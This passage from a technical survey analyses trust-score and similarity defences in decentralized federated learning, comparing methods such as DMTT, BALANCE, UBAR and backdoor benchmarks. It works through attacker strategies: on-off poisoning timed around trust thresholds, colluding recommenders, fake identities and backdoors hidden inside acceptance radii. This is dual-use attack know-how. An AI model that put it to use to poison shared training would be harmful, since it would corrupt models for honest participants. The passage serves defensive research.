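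The scheme is mainly a defence against selfish participants, who take models and send few or none. In tests with 20 and 50 participants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, selfish participants received fewer models than the others, and their own models were less accurate. Herath and colleagues also claim protection against malicious participants, including those that become malicious gradually, but their experiments include no poisoning. A lifetime count seems a poor choice against malicious participants.

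### The on-off attack

A neighbour that knows it is being scored can use a high score to get poisoned models included. Suppose the receiver uses a moving average with ρ = 0.2, scores good conduct 0.9 and bad conduct 0, and includes a neighbour only if its score at the start of the round is at least 0.5. An attacker with a score of 0.9 then sends a poisoned model in each of three rounds. The receiver includes all three, while the attacker's score falls to 0.72, 0.58 and 0.46, and excludes the attacker from the fourth round.

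One good round then brings the score back to 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.55, so the attacker can poison again. If it keeps alternating between poisoned and good rounds, its score after each good round falls toward 0.5 but never below it, so it can poison every second round indefinitely.

The receiver can make trust slower to gain than to lose. Suppose the score still falls at a rate of 0.2 but rises at only 0.02. A poisoned model takes an attacker from 0.5 to 0.4, and each good round then closes 2% of the gap to 0.9. The gap has to shrink from 0.5 to 0.4, which takes

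ln(0.4/0.5) / ln(0.98) ≈ 11 rounds

When trust rises more slowly than it falls, the attacker can therefore poison about once in twelve rounds. If its weight is 0.05 and the receiver clips at τ = 3, each poisoned model moves the receiver by at most 0.15. Over 120 rounds, these movements add up to at most 1.5, compared with at most 9 when trust rises and falls at equal rates.

Honest peers pay for this protection, because the receiver can't tell a repaired fault from a pause between attacks.

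| | Rise and fall at 0.2 | Rise at 0.02, fall at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds an attacker can poison, out of 120 | 60 | 10 |
| Good rounds an honest peer needs to return after 5 faulty ones | 2 | 21 |
| Good rounds it needs after 10 faulty ones | 4 | 35 |
| Average score of an honest peer that fails one round in ten | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The last row is the most worrying. If a peer's messages arrive corrupted one time in ten, at random, its average score is below the threshold, so the receiver excludes it most of the time. Slow recovery suits a network where honest peers rarely score badly. If they often do, the receiver needs a lower threshold or a smaller difference between the two rates.

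The weight function also matters, because the capped line (weight 0.15 times the score) has no threshold that an attacker can time its poisoning around. If the score rises and falls at equal rates, an attacker that poisons every second round still has a weight of 0.075 whenever it poisons. If the score rises more slowly than it falls, the attacker's score settles near 0.08 and its weight near 0.0125.

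All this assumes that the evidence arrives after the averaging, as in DeFTA, or is too noisy to act on alone. If a receiver can tell before averaging that a model is bad, it should reject that model whatever the sender's record. It must also keep observing the neighbours it has excluded, or they can never regain its trust.

### A trust score tested on label flipping

Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, tested a trust score with decay and recovery. In their setup, a coordinator keeps one shared model, selects 10 of 50 participants each round, and scores their updates on its own 1,000 labelled images. In fully serverless DFL, each receiver would have to score updates using its own images and its own model.

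The score combines four components, each from 0 to 1:

- A, usefulness: how the update changes accuracy on the coordinator's images, compared with the other updates in the same round
- C, consistency: a moving average of A with ρ = 0.2, which gets no credit for a round in which the coordinator rejected the update
- D, quality: how closely the update's direction matches the coordinate-wise median of all the updates, with a penalty for unusual length
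- U, participation: the share of the last ten rounds in which the coordinator selected the participant

The base score is 0.4A + 0.2C + 0.3D + 0.1U.

Measuring A relative to the other updates protects honest participants with unusual data. Suppose the median update lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the typical deviation from the median is 1 point. An update that lowers accuracy by 3 points is one deviation below the median and gets A ≈ 0.27. A rule that accepted only updates that improve accuracy would reject both this update and the median one.

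A participant that does better than its own recent average gets a recovery bonus of

0.1 · (1 − base score) · (A − recent average of A)

The bonus can close at most a tenth of the gap to full trust. Trust can still return quickly, because the coordinator recomputes the rest of the score each round and only C carries much history. For example, an honest participant with A = C = 0.5, D = 0.7 and U = 0.2 has a score of 0.53. If an attacker whose A and C have fallen to about 0 sends one equally good update, its C rises to 0.1 and its base score is 0.45. The bonus then raises its score to about 0.48, which is 90% of the honest participant's score.

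The score also falls by 2% for each round a participant is idle, which halves it after 35 rounds. But the published formula for active participants doesn't use their previous score, so this decay disappears as soon as the coordinator selects them again.

In the experiments, training on MNIST lasted 100 rounds, and in every round a fifth of the participants labelled each digit as the next one up. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five runs.

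| Method | Moderately uneven data | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.8 | 79.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5 | 89.4 |
| Weighting by A alone | 98.4 | 96.5 |
| Weighting by the full trust score | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| Full trust score and screening | 98.4 | 95.3 |

Plain averaging's final accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on moderately uneven data, so its apparent improvement on very uneven data means little. Accuracy varied far less under the three trust methods. On moderately uneven data, honest participants' scores settled near 0.48 and attackers' near 0.03. At those scores, two attackers among ten selected participants together hold about 1.5% of the weight, compared with 20% under plain averaging.

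Screening rejects an update outright if its usefulness is 3.5 typical deviations below the median or its quality is under 0.55. On moderately uneven data, it stopped 96% of malicious updates but also rejected 10% of honest ones. On very uneven data, it stopped 89% and rejected 23%, respectively. Shrestha and Joshi argue that explicit rejection is still worthwhile where an accepted update earns a reward. They did not examine which honest participants had their updates rejected, but I would guess it was those with the rarest data.

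The third and fourth rows show that weighting by A alone, which has no memory, did as well as the full trust score. This is expected when attackers misbehave in every round, because each round gives fresh evidence against them. Memory could matter against attackers that misbehave only in some rounds, but the study didn't include any. It also left out colluders, fake identities and backdoors.

### Evidence that does not come from the models

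An attacker controls the model it sends, so it has some control over any score based on that model. Robots and other wireless devices can also use physical evidence. Yemini and colleagues build on earlier work that measures how strongly a radio signal arrives from each direction. Two messages from the same device have very similar profiles, so a device that pretends to be several participants can be detected. The resulting observations average above 0.5 for honest senders and below 0.5 for malicious ones.

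One such observation may carry almost no information, but independent errors cancel out over many observations. If the honest agents stay connected and the observations are independent, then from some point on every honest agent classifies all its neighbours correctly. The honest agents then agree on a common value, however many malicious agents there are. A classical result shows that without such evidence, honest agents can always agree only if the malicious ones number less than half the network's connectivity, meaning the number of separate paths between any two agents. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023), a survey of this line of work, draws the same contrast.

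Honest agents may need many observations before they stop misjudging their neighbours. Suppose there are ten honest and ten malicious agents, and observations average 0.7 for honest senders and 0.3 for malicious ones. The earlier figure of 38 observations kept the error rate below 5% for one judgement of one neighbour. The bound proved by Yemini and colleagues requires 136 observations for a 95% chance that no honest agent ever misjudges any neighbour again.

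Agents that start averaging sooner may agree on a value that the attackers have shifted. The bound on this shift falls exponentially as the initial observation period gets longer. In this example, every 29 extra observations reduce the bound by a factor of ten.

The guarantee covers attackers that misbehave all the time. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) extends it to attackers that attack only in some rounds and look honest in the rest. With the same averages of 0.7 for honest behavior and 0.3 for attacks, an attacker that strikes in 40% of rounds has an average observation of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, which stays above a fixed threshold of 0.5 indefinitely.

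An agent can decide which neighbours to trust by comparing them with each other. It adds up all its observations of each neighbour and trusts every neighbour whose total is within a margin of the highest. The margin grows with the number of rounds t, roughly as √(t · ln t). Chance differences between honest neighbours grow only as √t, so they stay inside the margin. An attacker that attacks in a fixed share of rounds falls behind in proportion to t, so the agent eventually stops trusting it.

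However, an attacker lasts much longer if it attacks rarely. With a margin of √(1.1 · t · ln t), the agent takes about 20 rounds on average to exclude an attacker that attacks every round, about 230 for one that attacks in 40% of rounds, and about 6,000 for one that attacks in 10%. These attackers make about 20, 90 and 600 attacks before the agent excludes them, so attacking less often allows more attacks in total. Many training runs end long before round 6,000. Akgün and colleagues prove that agents will catch even attackers whose attacks become steadily rarer, as long as the attack probability falls more slowly than 1/√t.

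In DFL, the radio evidence would show who sent a message but not whether the model in it is any good, so a genuine camera with a clouded lens would pass every time. A receiver could feed validation scores into the same rule, but the proof assumes that all honest neighbours have the same average score. If the best neighbour averages 0.90 and another honest one averages 0.85, the second would fall outside the margin after about 3,600 rounds. Repeated tests on the same validation images also aren't independent.

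### Recommendations

A receiver has no record of a new neighbour, but other peers may have one. The receiver can save time by asking them, but they can lie, using false praise to raise an accomplice's score or slander to lower an honest peer's.

Suppose a receiver gives half the weight to its own evidence and half to the mean of four recommendations. It rates a neighbour 0.2 from its own evidence. One honest peer agrees, but three colluders report 1, so the mean is 0.8 and the combined score is 0.5, enough to pass the threshold. The colluders can also slander a neighbour that the receiver and the honest peer both rate 0.9. If they report 0, its combined score falls to 0.56.

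Taking the median of the recommendations works when one in four recommenders lies, but not when three in four do. Giving more weight to trusted recommenders helps only if peers that send good models also send honest recommendations. An attacker can send good models to earn trust and then lie in its recommendations, so the receiver should score each peer's models and recommendations separately.

Saxena and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Factor Trust-Driven Secure Communication Model for Cloud-Based Digital Twins*, put a ceiling on what praise can do. Their system runs simulations of physical equipment in the cloud and isn't a form of DFL, but the rule would carry over. It first takes a median or trimmed mean of the peers' reports, then caps the result:

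peer-reported trust ≤ κ₁ · (trust from performance over time) + κ₂ · (trust from current conduct), with κ₁ + κ₂ = 1

If the two direct scores are 0.2 and 0.3 and κ₁ = κ₂ = 0.5, praise cannot raise the peer-reported part above 0.25.

The cap has no matching floor, so it doesn't protect against slander. It also depends on the quality of the direct evidence, and the published formula for performance over time is flawed. The formula raises e to the power of minus the change in performance, which gives a client more trust when its performance drops. Reversing the sign would fix that, but a client that is always equally bad would still get a full score of 1 because its performance doesn't change. The experiments don't test the cap separately. Removing peer reports lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 92.0% but raised the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed attackers, from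 0.82 to 0.84.

With beta counts, the receiver can cap the combined weight of all recommendations at five rounds of its own experience. If colluders claim 1,000 good rounds for an accomplice, the accomplice starts with g = 5 and a score of 0.86. After ten bad rounds its score falls to 6/17 ≈ 0.35, whereas it would still be 0.99 if the receiver had taken the claim at face value. The same cap limits slander, which fades just as quickly once the receiver has seen the peer behave well.

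### Colluding groups

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, is the classic way to combine recommendations across a network. Each peer divides one unit of trust among the peers it has had good experiences with. The algorithm then repeatedly redistributes each peer's trust in these proportions, so a recommendation counts for more if it comes from a trusted peer. In each step, a fraction *a* of all trust goes back to a few peers that everyone trusts from the start.

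That fraction is what contains a colluding group. Suppose honest peers mistakenly give a share ε of their trust to the group, whose members trust only each other. If the group holds a share s of all trust, then after the scores settle

s = (1 − a) · (s + ε · (1 − s)), so s = (1 − a)ε / (a + (1 − a)ε)

With ε = 0.05 and a = 0.15, the group holds 22% of all trust. With a = 0, it ends up with all of it, because trust flows in and never leaves. The number of colluders doesn't appear in the formula, so creating more of them doesn't increase the group's share unless honest peers trust the new ones too.

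EigenTrust also ignores negative reports, which rules out direct slander but makes a peer with a terrible record look the same as an unknown one. A network without a server may have no peers that everyone trusts, but a receiver could instead send the fraction a back to the neighbours it trusts from its own experience.

Colluders can manipulate a similarity-based score even when peers don't exchange recommendations, as in the median-based method that Bouhaddi and Adi tested. It divides each neighbour's distance from the median by the standard deviation of those distances, turns the result into a score, and keeps a moving average in which the newest score has weight ρ = 0.3. Suppose three of a receiver's four neighbours collude and send identical models, and the fourth is honest and lies at distance 1 from theirs. The median is then the colluders' model, so each of them scores 1, the maximum.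 The standard deviation is 0.43, so the honest neighbour scores e^(−1/0.43) ≈ 0.1. Starting from 1, its reputation falls below 0.5 in three rounds. Averaging over more rounds would only delay this, because the colluders distort the scores every round.

Bouhaddi and Adi's full defence did equally well in a run where attackers appeared and disappeared during training. The paper doesn't report how often they switched, so the result is hard to compare with the on-off attack above.

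### Fake identities and new names

Slow recovery of trust is useless if an attacker can take a new name at will. If newcomers start at the threshold of 0.5, the attacker can poison in every round by using a new name each time. Bouhaddi and Adi start every neighbour at 1, so an attacker in their scheme regains full trust by changing its name.

A newcomer's starting score must be no higher than an attacker's score after being caught, or the attacker could gain trust by rejoining under a new identity. If newcomers start at 0.1 and trust rises by 0.02 per good round, all of them, including honest ones, need 35 good rounds to reach a threshold of 0.8.

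In the scheme of Herath and colleagues, newcomers' requests rank last. Each participant multiplies a request's priority score by the share of its own past requests that the requester has answered, which is zero for a stranger. In the experiments, every participant could request eight models per round but honest ones could send only five, so requesters ranked last would often get nothing. This discourages participants from leaving and rejoining as newcomers, but honest newcomers may struggle to get started, since others also prefer to request models from peers that have answered before.

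A waiting period applies to each identity separately, so an attacker with 35 fake identities can let them all wait in parallel and use a different one each round. The weights of fake identities also add up within a round, so ten with a weight of 0.015 each give the attacker a Byzantine weight of 0.15. Fake identities can outvote honest recommenders and invent links to one another to look well connected.

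A trust score alone cannot stop an attacker who creates many fake identities, because each one may have a good record until the attacker uses it. The receiver also needs to make identities hard to create or tie them to something physical. Radio profiles provide a physical tie for devices within range of each other, and a hospital network could admit members by contract. Where neither is possible, the receiver can limit the total weight of all recent arrivals, so that a hundred new identities have no more influence than one.

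## What happens when the two approaches are tested side by side?

Vaishnav and colleagues tested trust and similarity in the same network, under the same attack. They compared Krum, BALANCE and UBAR with their own trust-based method, DMTT (Dynamic MURMURA with Trusted Topology). They built DMTT for phones and wearable sensors that move, so each device's neighbours change from round to round. Devices also report their links to one another, so a Byzantine peer can send false link information too, for example by hiding its honest neighbours or claiming links that don't exist.

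### Three gates

In DMTT, a neighbour's model enters the average only if it passes three gates.

The compatibility gate uses MURMURA's score, which combines a model's accuracy and its uncertainty on the receiver's data. A neighbour's model must score at least 60% as high as the receiver's own.

The link gate checks whether a neighbour reports its links accurately. Each device sends a signed list of its current neighbours along with its model, and the list should include the receiver if the two have just exchanged messages. The receiver counts lists that include it as good and lists that omit it as bad, and multiplies its old counts by 0.9 before each update. The neighbour's link trust is the good share of the total, and it must be at least 0.25 to pass. If both counts start at 1, the link trust of a neighbour that always omits the receiver falls from 0.5 to 0.32 after one false list, and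 the neighbour is excluded after the second, when its trust falls to 0.23.

The norm gate rejects any model whose norm is more than five times that of the receiver's own.

The receiver selects at most five of the neighbours that pass, ranking them by 0.4 times compatibility, plus 0.3 times link trust, plus 0.2 times connection reliability, minus 0.1 times communication overhead. It gives its own model a weight of 0.5 and divides the rest among the selected neighbours according to their scores.

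DMTT also collects reports about links that the receiver can't observe. A report gets more weight if its source has high link trust and few devices have relayed it. If two witnesses with weights of 0.9 each confirm a link and a device known to send false reports, with a weight of 0.02, denies it, the link's confidence is 1.8/1.82, or about 99%. However, the formula for ranking neighbours doesn't use the resulting map of links, and the published settings list weights only for direct confirmations and contradictions. The experiments therefore seem to test the check on each neighbour's own list, but not the witness system.

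A careful liar could get past this check by including the receiver in its list and lying only about other links. It could also alternate between true and false lists. Vaishnav and colleagues argue that the receiver would remain very uncertain about such a neighbour and so penalise it. But with their settings, the two counts soon add up to about 10, the neighbour's link trust stays near 0.5, and the uncertainty is about 0.15, below the 0.3 at which the penalty begins. Even one true list in every three rounds would keep the neighbour above the 0.25 gate. A peer that poisons its model but tells the truth about its links also gets full link trust.

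### What the theorem bounds

Vaishnav and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared slope of the honest devices' combined loss. Besides the usual terms for honest training, it includes the term

(8/η² + 4L/η + 48L²/p²) · D², with D = Δ · (R + ηG) + δ_max · 5R

Here δ_max is the largest Byzantine weight at any honest device, and Δ measures how far the honest weights are from the ideal ones. R is the largest norm of an honest model, and the factor of 5 comes from the norm gate. G is an upper bound on the size of the gradients, η is the learning rate, L is the largest curvature, and p is the share of the honest models' squared disagreement that each round of averaging removes.

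If the gates work perfectly, D is zero and only the terms for honest training remain. But very small mistakes make the bound useless. Suppose R = 20, η = 0.01, Δ = 0 and Byzantine peers hold 1% of the weight. Then D = 1, and the 8/η² part alone is 80,000. To bring it down to 1, the Byzantine weight would have to be below 0.004%. As in BALANCE's theorem, a lower learning rate makes the bound looser.

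The theorem also takes δ_max as given, so it doesn't prove that the gates keep Byzantine weight low. It assumes that the weights each honest device receives from its honest peers sum to 1, which one-sided trust scores don't ensure. Vaishnav and colleagues leave asymmetric weights to future work. The proof requires averaging to bring honest models closer together in every round. It covers one training step per round, whereas the experiments used two passes through the data.

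The gates themselves guarantee much less than one would expect from the theorem. A model that points the opposite way from the receiver's and is five times as long is six times the receiver's norm away from it. If such models make up the neighbours' half of the average, they move the receiver by three times its norm in one round. For a receiver with norm 20, that is a move of 60, compared with at most 3 under BALANCE with r = 0.3 and α = 0.5.

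### The results for 100 mobile devices

The main experiment simulates 100 devices that move around a square 100 units wide and can communicate within 40 units. That range covers about half the square, so each device has around 50 neighbours. The experiment uses two non-IID datasets, one of phone recordings of six activities and one of readings from body-worn sensors during twelve activities. Between 10% and 80% of the devices are Byzantine. These devices send random noise with a standard deviation of 10 instead of useful parameters, and they send neighbour lists that name only other Byzantine devices.

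The table gives the average accuracy of honest devices in percent, over three runs. Dashes mark results that the paper shows only as curves.

| Method | Phone, 10–30% Byzantine | Phone, 40–60% | Phone, 80% | Body-worn sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only baseline | 92.0 to 92.3 | 91.9 to 92.2 | 92.7 | 82.3 to 87.3 |
| DMTT | 96.0 at 10%, 93.6 at 30% | 88.0 to 90.7 | 90.8 | above 82.9 |
| Krum | 76.8 to 88.7 | 73.4 to 81.9 | 92.7 | – |
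| BALANCE | – | 53.7 at 40%, 14.7 at 60% | 19.1 | 12.4 to 17.0 |
| UBAR | – | – | 22.5 | 89.4 at 10%, 39.5 at 50% |
| Plain averaging | below 22 | below 22 | below 22 | 6.4 to 9.5 |

DMTT never fell below 86.2% on the phone data or 82.9% on the body-worn sensors. Vaishnav and colleagues report that Byzantine models received exactly zero weight in every round. With 30% Byzantine devices, link trust settled near 0.99 for honest devices and 0.01 for Byzantine ones. None of the three methods compared with DMTT consistently beat the local-only baseline.

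DMTT did not always beat training alone, although Vaishnav and colleagues claim in their abstract that it did so on both datasets at every Byzantine fraction. On the phone data, it beat training alone only up to 30% Byzantine devices. It was one to four points below that baseline from 40% to 60%, and two points below at 80%. Krum beat DMTT at 80%, and UBAR may have beaten it at 40% and 50%, because Vaishnav and colleagues say that UBAR fell below the baseline only above 50%. On the body-worn sensors, they report that DMTT beat the baseline throughout.

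They attribute the decline to devices having too few honest neighbours in range. But even when 80% of devices were Byzantine, each device had about ten honest neighbours, twice as many as it was allowed to use. At 50%, it had about 25, yet accuracy was 88.6% whether the limit was three collaborators or seven. This suggests that devices were averaging with fewer than three neighbours, perhaps because the gates rejected most of the honest ones.

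The small test sets are another reason for caution, with only about 15 examples per device in the phone data. The paper describes no separate validation set, and its formula for the computation needed to score models includes passes over the test set. If the receiver chose neighbours using the same examples later used to measure its accuracy, DMTT's results are slightly too high.

A separate check with ten independent processes gave the same broad pattern as the simulation, though accuracy differed by up to seven points.

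### Which gate stopped the noise?

The norm gate alone could have blocked the noise. The phone network has 177,542 parameters, so random noise with a standard deviation of 10 has a norm of about 4,200 (10 × √177,542). With standard starting values, an honest network of this shape begins with a norm of about 11. That norm would have to grow beyond 840 before the gate let the noise through.

The compatibility gate may not have stopped the noise. Enormous parameters produce enormous outputs, which MURMURA counts as strong evidence, so the uncertainty is close to zero. A model that guesses among six activities is right about 17% of the time, so with MURMURA's published weights it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.17 ≈ 0.58. A receiver with 95% accuracy and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.88, which puts the gate at 0.53, and the noise passes. A test of accuracy alone would easily have rejected it.

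The link gate excludes devices that send false lists, but probably not from the start. If both counts begin at 1, a device still passes after its first false list. Vaishnav and colleagues report zero Byzantine weight in every round, so something other than the gate must have stopped the noise in the round when the device passed. The false lists also made Byzantine devices easier to catch, because DMTT could exclude them for the lists alone, regardless of their models.

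No run removed a gate, so the experiment doesn't show that trust was necessary. Vaishnav and colleagues did vary four settings one at a time, including the link-trust threshold and the number of collaborators, and accuracy changed by about half a point or less. They take this as a sign that DMTT needs little tuning, but accuracy would also stay stable if the attack was crude enough to be caught at any reasonable threshold.

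### How BALANCE can do so well and so badly

Fang and colleagues also tested BALANCE on smartphone motion recordings with random-noise attackers, and the highest error for any participant was only 0.05. In the DMTT comparison, BALANCE's average accuracy on phone recordings was 54% when 40% of devices were Byzantine and 15% when 60% were.

The second result is hard to explain under BALANCE's published rule. A receiver that wrongly rejects honest neighbours trains alone, which gave 92% accuracy here. For its accuracy to fall to chance, it must average in harmful models. But noise with norm 4,200 lies more than 100 acceptance radii from an ordinary receiver, even with the lenient setting r = 2.

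The most likely cause seems to be a difference in implementation. Vaishnav and colleagues don't list the rival methods' settings or how many poisoned models each method accepted. The published BALANCE formula fails when no neighbour passes, and a version that averaged every neighbour in that case would include the noise. UBAR's collapse is also puzzling, because its loss test should nearly always reject a random network.

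Krum's results more likely come from selecting honest models that didn't suit the receiver's data than from selecting compromised ones. Vaishnav and colleagues say the false lists made Krum select compromised models, but Krum doesn't use the lists. Selecting one model full of noise would also have reduced accuracy to chance, and Krum stayed well above that. At 80% Byzantine, Krum matched the local-only baseline exactly in every run, which suggests that each device was selecting its own model.

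Rangwala and Buyya, who co-wrote DMTT, also created MURMURA and worked on SketchGuard. SketchGuard, which uses the same software framework, describes random noise as the easiest attack for a distance filter to reject. In its tests, BALANCE's results depended strongly on where attackers placed their models. On handwritten letters and digits with r = 2 and 30% Byzantine participants, the error was 0.29 when poisoned models lay 5% outside the acceptance radius and 0.90 when they lay 5% inside it. With poisoned models 5% inside the radius, the error fell to 0.57 at r = 1 and 0.34 at r = 0.5.

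BALANCE can therefore work well with r = 0.3 and related starting models, as in Fang and colleagues' experiments, but fail when the radius is wider and the attacker stays inside it. This explains how good and bad results can both be genuine, but not why BALANCE failed against noise in the DMTT experiment.

### Comparisons with hidden backdoors

The BackDFL benchmark is a harder test because its attackers try to keep accuracy on ordinary inputs high. Bouchiha and colleagues compared distance filters, UBAR's loss test and clipping against the same attacks. One attack, Neurotoxin, makes small changes to selected parameters, while two others, A3FL and IBA, also optimise the trigger pattern.

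The table shows how often, in percent, the trigger worked on the worst-hit honest participant with non-IID data. Figures before the slash are for CIFAR-10 photographs, and those after it are for traffic signs. The last column gives the worst-off participant's accuracy on clean images, taking the lowest result across the three attacks.

| Defence | Neurotoxin | A3FL | IBA | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
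| BALANCE | 55 / 51 | 50 / 46 | 86 / 57 | 77 / 87 |
| ABALANCE | 49 / 10 | 49 / 7 | 91 / 37 | 76 / 93 |
| UBAR | 23 / 7 | 82 / 26 | 81 / 40 | 71 / 80 |
| DFL-Dual | 21 / 46 | 34 / 80 | 82 / 77 | 76 / 91 |
| ClippedGossip | 69 / 83 | 39 / 90 | 81 / 87 | 75 / 91 |
| Norm clipping | 26 / 29 | 39 / 53 | 84 / 75 | 78 / 94 |

The IBA attack got past all thirteen defences on CIFAR-10, and its trigger worked at least 68% of the time even with IID data. Among the other results, no approach was consistently best. UBAR did better than BALANCE against all three attacks on traffic signs, but its worst-off participant classified only 80% of clean signs correctly. On CIFAR-10, however, the A3FL attack succeeded far more often against UBAR than against BALANCE. Bouchiha and colleagues conclude that the loss test adds little protection against targeted backdoors.

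UBAR's success on traffic signs may come partly from averaging fewer models. A participant that trains alone can't receive a backdoor from its neighbours, so any rule that rejects nearly all of their models will look secure. The benchmark has no local-only baseline, so we can't tell how much of UBAR's protection comes from isolation.

ClippedGossip had the highest average backdoor success rate of the thirteen methods. An attacker can push the model again every round, and a backdoor needs only a small change to it. This result is consistent with ClippedGossip's theorem, which bounds the gradient of the honest participants' loss but doesn't cover how the model classifies images containing the backdoor trigger.

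The shape of the network also changed the ranking. Bouchiha and colleagues tested Neurotoxin on phone recordings in six kinds of network. Without a defence, the trigger's peak success rate ranged from 65% in a large regular network to 98% in a ring. Only UBAR and ABALANCE suppressed the backdoor within six rounds in all six networks. ABALANCE is the researchers' own variant of BALANCE, so an independent test would be useful here too.

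*Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested the similarity-based rule FLTrust with a central server and found that it never excluded a malicious client completely. These clients kept trust scores of 0.23 to 0.25 because at least 64% of their data were clean. FLTrust slowed the backdoor but did not eliminate it. It lowers malicious clients' weights and also limits the length of their updates, so its benefit could come from either.

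*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) argues that reputations based on validation accuracy become unreliable under backdoors and other subtle attacks. It proposes filtering updates by how well they fit with the others, then raising or lowering each participant's reputation based on the result. This avoids that weakness of validation, but it can again penalize honest participants whose data is unusual.

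All the DFL comparisons above also leave out drift. DMTT's devices move, but each keeps the same data throughout, and the Byzantine devices are malicious from the first round. No device has a sensor that slowly fails, and none meets a new condition before its neighbours do.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Testing could start with DMTT, whose three gates can be switched on or off in only eight combinations. Running all eight under the original attack would show whether the norm gate is enough by itself. A second attack, with truthful lists and poisoned models of ordinary norm, would test the compatibility gate alone.

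Answering the larger question requires an experiment that varies the signal and the limit on influence separately. One set of receivers would score neighbours by similarity, another by accuracy on validation data, a third by both, and a fourth would weight all neighbours equally. Each set would run with and without clipping. The similarity score should use the angle between updates, because a distance test like BALANCE's already limits influence, which would make the two effects harder to separate.

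Suppose the worst-off honest participant reached these accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| Signal | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 60% | 80% |
| Validation accuracy | 70% | 82% |

When the receiver uses similarity, adding clipping gains 20 points, and then switching to validation gains only two more. Comparing similarity without clipping to validation with clipping would therefore make trust appear 22 points better. A comparison between two complete methods, such as DMTT and BALANCE, can't separate the effect of clipping from the effect of switching to validation.

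For a fair comparison, all versions need the same weight function, starting models and number of tuning attempts. They should also give neighbours the same total weight when nobody attacks, because a receiver that gives its neighbours less weight will be harder to poison. The self-weight, which is the weight a receiver gives its own model, has a large effect. When Bouchiha and colleagues lowered it to 0.3 under the A3FL attack on traffic signs, backdoor success reached 39% to 50% for UBAR and three clipping or noise-based defences, but stayed at or below 7% for ABALANCE.

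The scoring data should be separate from the test data. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a server-based study of backdoors in intrusion detection, follows this rule. Its server scores clients on at least 1,024 samples that no client has. In DFL, each receiver would have to hold back some of its own examples for validation, and the comparison should vary the size of that set.

A useful control would be to compute the trust scores normally and then shuffle them among the neighbours. This keeps the same mix of high and low weights but removes the link between each weight and the neighbour it was computed for. If shuffled scores work equally well, the benefit comes from the weight function or the clipping. Shrestha and Joshi took a similar approach by testing parts of their trust score separately.

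The peers should include the hard cases as well as random noise:

- attackers that stay just inside the acceptance radius
- attackers that plant a backdoor while keeping good accuracy on clean data
- attackers that behave well until they have earned trust
- a camera whose lens gradually clouds over
- a camera that sees snow before the others do

The two cameras need opposite treatment, so the experiment should also measure accuracy on snowy images after the snow has spread.

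Besides average accuracy, the comparison should include, for each version, the accuracy of the worst-off honest participant, how often a backdoor works on the worst-hit one, how many honest neighbours are rejected, and how each participant compares with its own local-only baseline. If accuracy varies between runs by 2 points, three independent runs per version can reliably detect only differences of about 3.3 points or more. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about eight runs per version.
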